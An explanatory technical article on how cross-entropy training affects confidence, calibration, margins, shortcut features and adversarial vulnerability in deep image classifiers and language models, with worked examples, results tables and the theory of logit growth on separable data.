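# Cross-Entropy Training, Overconfidence and Feature Use in Deep Classifiers

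## Cross-entropy, confidence, margins and features

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, also known as log-loss. It depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. Several groups of researchers argue that, as a result, networks become overconfident, rely on a few easy cues in the input, and can change their answers when the input changes only slightly.

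### From logits to loss

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. For one photograph of a cat, its last layer outputs a score of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so a further step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

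where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponentials here are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, cat, and that largest probability (0.67) is its confidence.

The cross-entropy loss on this photograph is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the labelled class $y$:

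$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For the label "cat" this gives 0.41. Had the label been "dog", the same output would have cost 1.41.

Now double all three logits, and then double them again.

| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Predicted class | Confidence | Loss if the label is cat | Loss if the label is dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | cat | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| 4, 2, 0 | cat | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
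| 8, 4, 0 | cat | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Doubling the logits keeps them in the same order, so the prediction stays the same while the confidence rises. Whether the loss falls depends on whether the prediction was right. While a network still misclassifies some training examples, larger logits lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others, which limits how large the logits grow. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, shrinks in size from −0.335 in the top row to −0.018 in the bottom one, but no finite logits bring it to zero. For some classes of model, mathematicians have proved that training past the last mistake widens the gaps between the logits without limit, pushing confidence on the training data toward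 1.

Cross-entropy is a sound way to score probabilities, because the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recalls this standard result. Suppose that 80% of the photographs with a certain blurry appearance show cats and the rest show dogs. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on all of them has an average loss of 0.50, and one that gives 0.95 has an average loss of 0.64. Cross-entropy therefore penalises overconfidence over the whole population. Overconfidence can still arise because training sets are finite. Each photograph typically occurs once in the training set, with one label, and a large network can fit all of them.

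### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example that 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is on average higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless, such as a three-class classifier that answers at random with a confidence of one third on balanced data.

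Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and researchers have to group them. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

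Suppose the cat, dog and horse network classifies 100 new photographs, and we sort them into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for higher confidence. The low bin holds 20 photographs with a mean confidence of 0.45, and the network gets 8 right, an accuracy of 0.40. The high bin holds 80 photographs with a mean confidence of 0.95, and the network gets 68 right, an accuracy of 0.85. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09.

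ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but not its direction. If the network had got 13 of the 20 low-confidence photographs right instead of 8, it would have been underconfident in that bin by 0.20, and the ECE would have risen to 0.12. Yet its average confidence (0.85) would have been only 0.04 above its average accuracy (0.81). A high ECE therefore shows miscalibration, but showing overconfidence requires comparing mean confidence with accuracy. High confidence alone does not show overconfidence either. *ADS-C* (2026) gives a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and whether that is too high depends on how often the network is right.

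Temperature scaling can reverse the doubling in the table. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which an engineer chooses after training using a separate set of examples. A temperature of 2 turns 4, 2, 0 back into 2, 1, 0. Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022) note in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* that this softens the confidences without changing the predicted labels.

### Output margin and input margin

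Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, complains that the literature uses "margin" interchangeably for several quantities. Two of them matter most here.

The output margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the prediction is right. For the cat photograph it is 2 − 1 = 1, and doubling the logits doubles it. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a network needs only one score $f(x)$. The output margin is then the label $y$ times the score, $y f(x)$, and the cross-entropy loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$.

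The input margin is how far an input has to move before the classifier labels it differently. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the radius of the largest ball around a training input inside which the predicted class stays correct. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes.

A classifier can become more confident about an example without moving its decision boundary further from it. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the score is $w(x-2)$ with $w$ positive, so that the classifier answers +1 for any $x$ above 2 and −1 for any $x$ below it. If training increases $w$, the score of an example at $x = 2.5$ with the label +1 rises, but the example remains 0.5 from the boundary.

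| Weight $w$ | Output margin | Confidence | Loss | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.5 |

The loss falls by a factor of 10,000, but the decision boundary does not move. An input at 2.5 is therefore as easy to push across the boundary at the end of training as at the start, although the classifier is now almost certain of its predictions on both sides.

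The steepness of the score links the two margins. Khazem (2026) proves in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* that a perturbation cannot change the predicted class if it is smaller than the output margin divided by the local sensitivity, which bounds how fast the differences between logits can change near the input. The guarantee applies only where that bound holds. In the example, the output margin is $0.5w$ and the sensitivity is $w$, so $w$ cancels and 0.5 remains. The same cancellation occurs in any linear classifier, which is why theorists fix the size of the weights before they compare output margins. The max-margin solution, which recurs in the proofs about cross-entropy, is the error-free classifier whose smallest output margin is largest for a fixed weight norm.

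Margins are harder to measure in deep networks, whose decision boundaries curve through spaces with thousands of dimensions. Mouton notes that researchers regard the exact input margin as intractable to compute. They estimate it instead, for example by dividing the gap between two logits by the size of its gradient, or by searching for a nearby input that the network labels differently. A successful search gives only an upper limit, since a closer point may exist. Distances measured inside the network can't replace the input margin either. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that a large margin in the second-to-last layer can go with a very small one in the input, because the earlier layers may stretch small differences into large ones.

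### Stable and shortcut features

From here on, a feature is a property of the input that the prediction depends on, meaning that the logits change if the property changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Some papers define features more technically. Nar and colleagues use the word for the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) defines features as directions computed from the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Applying results about these features to an input property, such as a bird's colour, requires a further argument.

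The standard example is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. About 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, and only 56 of these show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

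The bird's body is a stable feature because its relation to the label holds outside the training data. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. A rule based only on the background would score 95% on the training images and 50% on the test images, and it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model is least accurate. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the standard way and measured a worst-group test accuracy of 60.0%, compared with an average of 97.3% when they weighted the groups by their proportions in the training data.

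Those same networks classified all the training images correctly, so for the 240 or so exceptions they must have used something besides the background, either the bird or incidental details of those particular photographs. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is odd for networks to use the background at all. In Waterbirds the body determines the label, so the background adds no information, and a network could drive its training loss to zero with the stable feature alone.

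Which feature counts as the right one is partly a human decision. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended feature. Shape would have solved the training task equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

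### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a small change to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method produced this change by shifting every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raised the loss.

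The size of a change to an input is usually measured by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker can move an input by at most a distance ε, a correctly classified input has an adversarial example within that limit when its input margin is smaller than ε. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate quantity, the robust margin, which is the lowest output margin anywhere within ε of the input. An adversarial example exists if the robust margin is negative.

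When a network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the failure differs from one caused by an adversarial example. Nobody has searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify the image, and the image may lie far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

### Three claims about cross-entropy

The argument against cross-entropy has three parts:

1. Cross-entropy training produces overconfidence.
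2. The same pressure towards ever larger logits narrows the set of features that a network uses.
3. This makes classifiers easier to attack.

Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy leads to overconfidence because it keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the classification error has reached zero (see the first table). Guo and colleagues describe the same process, but they found that network size and regularisation (constraints that limit how closely a network fits its training data) were also associated with changes in calibration, and they declined to claim causality.

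Researchers have proposed two rival explanations for why networks rely on shortcut features. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that once an easy feature is enough to classify an example, that example's gradient shrinks and the network stops learning anything else from it. Puli and colleagues attribute this reliance to cross-entropy training's tendency toward max-margin solutions, which in their setting can depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature.

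Nar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples partly to cross-entropy, in combination with training data whose features span few dimensions. Pezeshki and colleagues observe that the boundary in a two-dimensional example ends up very close to the data, and write more cautiously that this "could lead to adversarial vulnerability".

Overconfidence need not be the cause of narrow feature use or vulnerability to attack. Both may have causes outside the loss. The stars and moons network had a shortcut available because of how the experimenters placed the shapes, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by linearity. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs (the size of a CIFAR-10 image) and weights of average size 0.1, changing every input by just 0.01 can shift the score by about 3. Alternatively, cross-entropy may cause both problems and the overconfidence too. Dividing the logits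 of a Waterbirds network by 10 would lower its confidence sharply without moving its decision boundary or changing which birds it misclassifies. Training with cross-entropy may still be responsible for those errors, because the pressure towards larger logits may have shaped the boundary during training.

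## How overconfident trained classifiers are

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured much larger networks and found most of them miscalibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) typically between 4% and 10%. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, whose shortcut connections make such a deep network trainable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

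| Data | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 0.25 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet, 152 layers | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.22 |

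A network with a confidence of 1 in every prediction would have an ECE equal to its error rate. For an overconfident network, the last column therefore shows roughly how close its confidence is to 1. The ResNet's ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 is about three quarters of the maximum for a network with so few errors. The ECE on SVHN is tiny mostly because the error rate is low.

Most of the miscalibration was a matter of scale. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%.

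Guo and colleagues also varied the networks one property at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE on CIFAR-100. Adding batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network) to a six-layer network also raised ECE, although accuracy improved slightly. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept lowering the ECE well past the point where accuracy was best.

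### Test loss can rise while test error falls

The same researchers tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the size of the training steps tenfold, and both test loss and test error dropped immediately. The test loss then rose again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Average test loss can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose a network gets 71 of 100 test images right. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on those 71 and 0.1 on the other 29, for an average loss of 0.83. After more training, it gets 73 right, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on those and 0.01 on the other 27. Each mistake now adds twice as much loss, so the average rises to 1.26. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that the temperature needed to correct their network's confidence rose throughout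 training.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, separate the two effects. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(f)$ for the expected loss of a classifier $f$, and let $g$ be any function that replaces the probabilities $f$ outputs with other probabilities. Then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

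The calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible correction of the probabilities would remove. The refinement error is what remains, and it depends on how well the outputs separate the classes. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a group of photographs, 90% of which show cats and the rest dogs. Its average loss on them is 0.470. Replacing 0.99 with 0.9 brings the loss down to 0.325, so the calibration error is 0.145 and the refinement error 0.325. (Calibration error in this sense is measured in units of loss, unlike ECE.)

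Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement errors that make up the loss for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error did, and the total loss was lowest between those two points. They suggest this happens because cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher confidence once the network separates the training images. If the network does worse on new images, that confidence is too high there, even though the network may still be getting better at telling the classes apart.

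They had switched off weight decay for that run to exaggerate the effect. With weight decay on, they compared stopping at the epoch with the lowest validation loss and stopping at the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, which approximates the refinement error. They then corrected the temperature of every chosen network. The second rule lowered the final test loss from 0.161 to 0.154 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.015 to 0.983 on CIFAR-100, and made almost no difference on SVHN. The two minima therefore come at different times in ordinary training, but using the first rule instead of the second raises the test loss by only a few per cent.

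### Newer architectures are better calibrated

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ImageNet with newer models. These included Vision Transformers, which apply an architecture designed for language to image patches, and MLP-Mixers, which also lack the convolutions (small sliding filters) of a ResNet. Both families were more accurate than the ImageNet networks of Guo and colleagues and better calibrated, before and after temperature scaling.

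The old pattern still held within most families, but on a smaller scale. A large Vision Transformer had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for a smaller one. Longer pretraining (training on a large general dataset before the final task) had a similar effect on a large ResNet, cutting its error from 23.2% to 17.6% while raising its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. The amount of pretraining data had little effect. A smaller ResNet had an ECE of 1.85% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Since neither size nor pretraining explained the gaps between families, Minderer and colleagues point to architecture as a major influence, though they did not isolate which part of it was responsible.

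Most of the models tested were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and more so on blurred or pixelated ones. One family was strongly underconfident, and it was the only one whose developers had used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 1.

Classifiers trained with cross-entropy can also be underconfident, even without label smoothing. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) reports a Vision Transformer trained with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 that had an accuracy of 99.2% and an ECE of 3.8%. Overconfidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the error rate, here 0.8%, so at least 3 of the 3.8 points came from underconfidence.

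Small differences in ECE between papers mean little, because ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images. Minderer and colleagues also found that, in one family of ResNets, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

### Near-certainty

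Some classifiers are still extremely confident. *ADS-C*, a paper on preventing people from copying a classifier by querying it, gives figures for three networks from 2026. The table shows the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the output margin whenever the prediction is right.

| Data | Network | Median confidence | Median logit gap | Inputs with a gap below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
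| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | above 0.99999 | 14.4 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.9996 | 8.3 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.994 | 5.5 | 13.4% |

A gap of 14.4 means the network assigns its top class about 1.8 million times the probability of its second. But the gap varies widely between inputs. On CIFAR-100 it is below 0.7 for a tenth of the inputs and above 15 for another tenth.

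*ADS-C* calls these networks severely overconfident, but their median confidences alone do not show this. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet classified 72% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. A calibrated network could have the same accuracy and a median confidence of 0.994 if its confidence averaged about 0.45 on the half of the images where it was less confident.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, measured how confident networks are around their training images. They trained five architectures for 500 epochs on 5,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For each training image, they found the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. They then sampled 500 random points around the image at each of several fractions of that distance and averaged the probability that the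 network gave to the image's label. For virtually every training image, this average stayed almost exactly 1 out to between 20% and 30% of the distance.

Near-certainty at random points near an image does not imply a large input margin, so it is compatible with the existence of adversarial examples. Chidambaram and Ge note that an attacker can change a prediction on CIFAR images by moving about 0.1 in Euclidean distance, while the smallest distance between differently labelled images in their data was about 10. The attacker chooses the direction of the step. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and a random step in that many dimensions typically moves only about 1/55 of its length along any one chosen direction. A random step of length 2 therefore moves about 0.04 in the direction that an attacker would pick.

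The result held when the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Nothing about an image then predicts its label, so a calibrated network would give a new image a confidence of 0.1, yet these networks gave confidence near 1 in wide regions around each memorised example. Reaching zero training error seems to matter more than the number of epochs. Three of the five architectures already showed much the same pattern on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs, and the networks with the steadiest confidence were those that no longer made training errors. The pattern did not hold around held-out test images, partly because the networks misclassified some of them.

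Chidambaram and Ge also prove that temperature scaling cannot fix such a network if classes overlap. In a region where two classes are equally common, the network gives nearly all the probability to one label when the input is close to a training image with that label. A higher temperature spreads the probability over all $k$ classes rather than just those two, and the distance from the true probabilities then grows like $\log k$, as it does for random guessing. Matching the true probabilities is a stricter standard than calibration, which even random guessing can meet, so the theorem is compatible with the low ECE that Guo and colleagues obtained from temperature scaling.

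### Language models

A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers pretrain it with cross-entropy on the token that came next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. This suggests that cross-entropy alone is not enough to cause overconfidence.

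Calibration is harder to assess for longer answers, because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, used a second model to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

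Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the loss itself. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its expected loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its test loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that models learn any such adjustment during pretraining if it is easy to learn. A model can make the adjustment only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing, and step-by-step reasoning makes that difficult.

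Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example responses and then reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. The post-trained models were worse calibrated in all three families tested. The paper also used each base model to score its post-trained version's answers. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the ECE computed from the post-trained model's probabilities and the second is the ECE computed from the base model's.

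| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU (multiple choice) | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% → 3.1% | 10.7% → 3.8% | 52.6% → 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1% → 11.2% | 25.7% → 3.9% | 60.1% → 32.2% |
| Olmo2 7B | 21.2% → 2.7% | 24.7% → 4.7% | 44.6% → 21.3% |

Both figures in each pair are for the same answers, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. But on some questions, even the base model's probabilities are far from the accuracy, as the SQuAD column shows. The average token probability also reflects how predictable the wording is, not only whether the answer is right.

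Tan and colleagues tested Olmo2 checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, and all of them were worse calibrated than the base model. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses cross-entropy, so the same loss can accompany good calibration at one stage and worse calibration at the next. Reinforcement learning can add to overconfidence in another way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the models used to score responses often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. An assistant's overconfidence is therefore poor evidence about the effects of cross-entropy training.

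### Why pretraining might be different

One difference is that Berta and colleagues trained their image networks for 300 epochs, whereas language-model pretraining usually passes over most of its text once or a few times. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument is about test loss, but an optimiser lowers training loss. When most of the text is new to the model, the two losses are close, and correcting overconfidence lowers both. An image network that has memorised its training set is right on every training example, so lowering its confidence would raise the training loss, even if it would lower the test loss.

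Label noise may also limit confidence. Many different words can follow "The weather today is", and a model that gave one of them a probability near 1 would incur a high loss whenever another appeared. Finite logits therefore minimise the training loss, as long as the model cannot tell the occurrences of the phrase apart. That condition did not hold in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment with purely random labels. The noise did not limit confidence there, because each image had only one label and the networks could memorise them all.

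Both points suggest that overconfidence depends on separability, meaning whether the model can fit every training example without error. Image networks often can, but a language model in pretraining cannot. This would also explain why a smaller dataset makes overconfidence worse. With cross-entropy, Hui and colleagues measured an ECE of 17.9% on CIFAR-100 and 40.3% on a subset of it. On enwik8, a Wikipedia text dataset used for next-character prediction, the ECE rose from 9.3% to 18.9% when they used only part of the data.

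Accuracy fell sharply in both cases, which left more room for overconfidence. If nearly all of the CIFAR-100 gap was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 95% to 82%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 42%. The comparison is consistent with the separability explanation but doesn't isolate its effect, because a smaller dataset also gives a network less to learn from.

These measurements do not show that cross-entropy causes overconfidence. LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet were trained with the same loss, but their ECEs on CIFAR-100 differed by a factor of more than three, so something else must explain the difference. Cross-entropy could still be necessary for both to be overconfident. Testing this requires training the same architecture on the same data with another loss. Temperature scaling cannot test it, because it changes the confidence only after training.

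## Proofs that confidence keeps growing during training

Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence when averaged over a whole population, but mathematicians have proved that minimising it on a training set can push confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

Take the blurry photographs again, 80% of which show cats and the rest dogs. A two-class network with score $z$ gives "cat" the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If it cannot tell these photographs apart, it gives them all the same score, and its expected loss is

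$$0.8\,\log(1+e^{-z}) + 0.2\,\log(1+e^{z})$$

The derivative is $\sigma(z) - 0.8$, which is zero when the probability is 0.8, at a score of ln 4, or about 1.39. Above that score, a further increase adds more loss on the dogs than it removes on the cats. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if the true probabilities minimise its expected value.

Now suppose the training set contains ten of these photographs, eight of cats and two of dogs, and the network is large enough to recognise each one by incidental details. It can give each photograph its own score, so the scores need not stay at 1.39. Raising a cat's score or lowering a dog's always reduces the loss. With an output margin of 5 on all ten, the average training loss is 0.0067, compared with 0.50 for a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 every time.

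The incidental details don't help with new photographs. If the network gives each one a score of 5, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.0067 + 0.2 × 5.0067, or about 1.0. At a score of 10, the expected loss is 2.0, even though the training loss has fallen almost to zero.

### How quickly the logits grow

For one example with output margin $m$, the two-class loss and its derivative are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

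The size of the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. This probability shrinks exponentially as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training never stops raising the margin.

In the simplest case, training changes the margin directly, at a rate equal to the size of the gradient:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m + e^{m} = t + 1$$

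starting from $m = 0$, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For large $t$ the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so the margin is about $\log t$ and the loss about $1/t$.

| Output margin | Confidence | Loss | Gradient size | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 22,035 |

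The margin takes about 144 times as long to grow from 5 to 10 as from 0 to 5. Once the margin is large, doubling the training time adds only about 0.69 to it, but this halves the probability of the wrong class.

Weight decay stops this growth. If the margin equals a single weight $w$ and the loss includes a penalty of $0.0005w^2$, the penalty contributes a gradient of $0.001w$. This cancels the cross-entropy gradient at a margin of about 5.2, where the confidence is 0.995. The proofs of unlimited growth therefore assume training without weight decay.

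### Linear classifiers

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the same thing happens to a linear classifier with many examples and many weights. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the weights, and $\mathbf{x}_n$ and $y_n$ the $n$th input and its label, +1 or −1. Each step adds to $\mathbf{w}$ a sum of the vectors $y_n\mathbf{x}_n$, each multiplied by a positive number.

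If the data are separable, some weight vector $\mathbf{w}_*$ classifies every example correctly, which means that every $y_n\mathbf{x}_n$ has a positive dot product with $\mathbf{w}_*$. Any sum of the $y_n\mathbf{x}_n$ with positive multipliers then also has a positive dot product with $\mathbf{w}_*$, so it cannot be zero. The negative gradient is such a sum, so the gradient is not zero at any finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps brings the gradient of this loss towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without bound. All the output margins then grow without bound too.

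Soudry and colleagues also found the direction in which the weights grow:

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

Here $t$ counts steps, and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1. It points in the same direction as the max-margin solution. The remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so its effect on the direction of the weights shrinks as $t$ grows.

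The max-margin solution appears because the gradient comes to depend on fewer and fewer examples. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 148 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 10, assuming inputs of similar size. If the weights then double in length, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, the examples with the smallest margins determine the direction of the weights almost alone, which affects which features the classifier uses.

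The direction's distance from the max-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, much more slowly than the loss, which shrinks like $1/t$. Halving that distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Any optimiser that drives cross-entropy towards zero must produce ever larger output margins, but the direction in which the weights grow depends on the optimiser. In a two-dimensional experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, had not reached the max-margin direction after two million epochs.

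Other losses also cause this growth. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a loss that keeps decreasing as the margin grows has no minimum at finite weights on separable data. The hinge loss is zero once the margin passes a set value, so gradient descent can typically stop at finite weights. Some losses would raise the scores faster than cross-entropy. If the gradient shrank with the margin $m$ like $1/m^2$ instead of $e^{-m}$, the margin would grow roughly like the cube root of $3t$ and reach about 40 in the time that cross-entropy takes to reach 10.

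### Loss and error on new images

The max-margin solution makes no mistakes on the training set, but it usually makes some on new data. Once the direction has nearly settled, further training scales up the scores of misclassified examples along with all the others. The loss on a confident mistake is roughly the size of the score, so Soudry and colleagues could prove that the validation loss grows at least as fast as $\log t$ if the max-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example. Morosini and colleagues note that cross-entropy increases the margins of training examples, but nothing increases the margins of misclassified test examples.

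To see whether a deep network behaves similarly, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. The table shows the norm of the last layer's weights.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
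| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grew roughly logarithmically, rising by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400, an eightfold increase in training time, and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000, a tenfold increase. Over the second period, the training loss fell by a factor of about 67, which is faster than $1/t$, so the linear theory does not match every detail.

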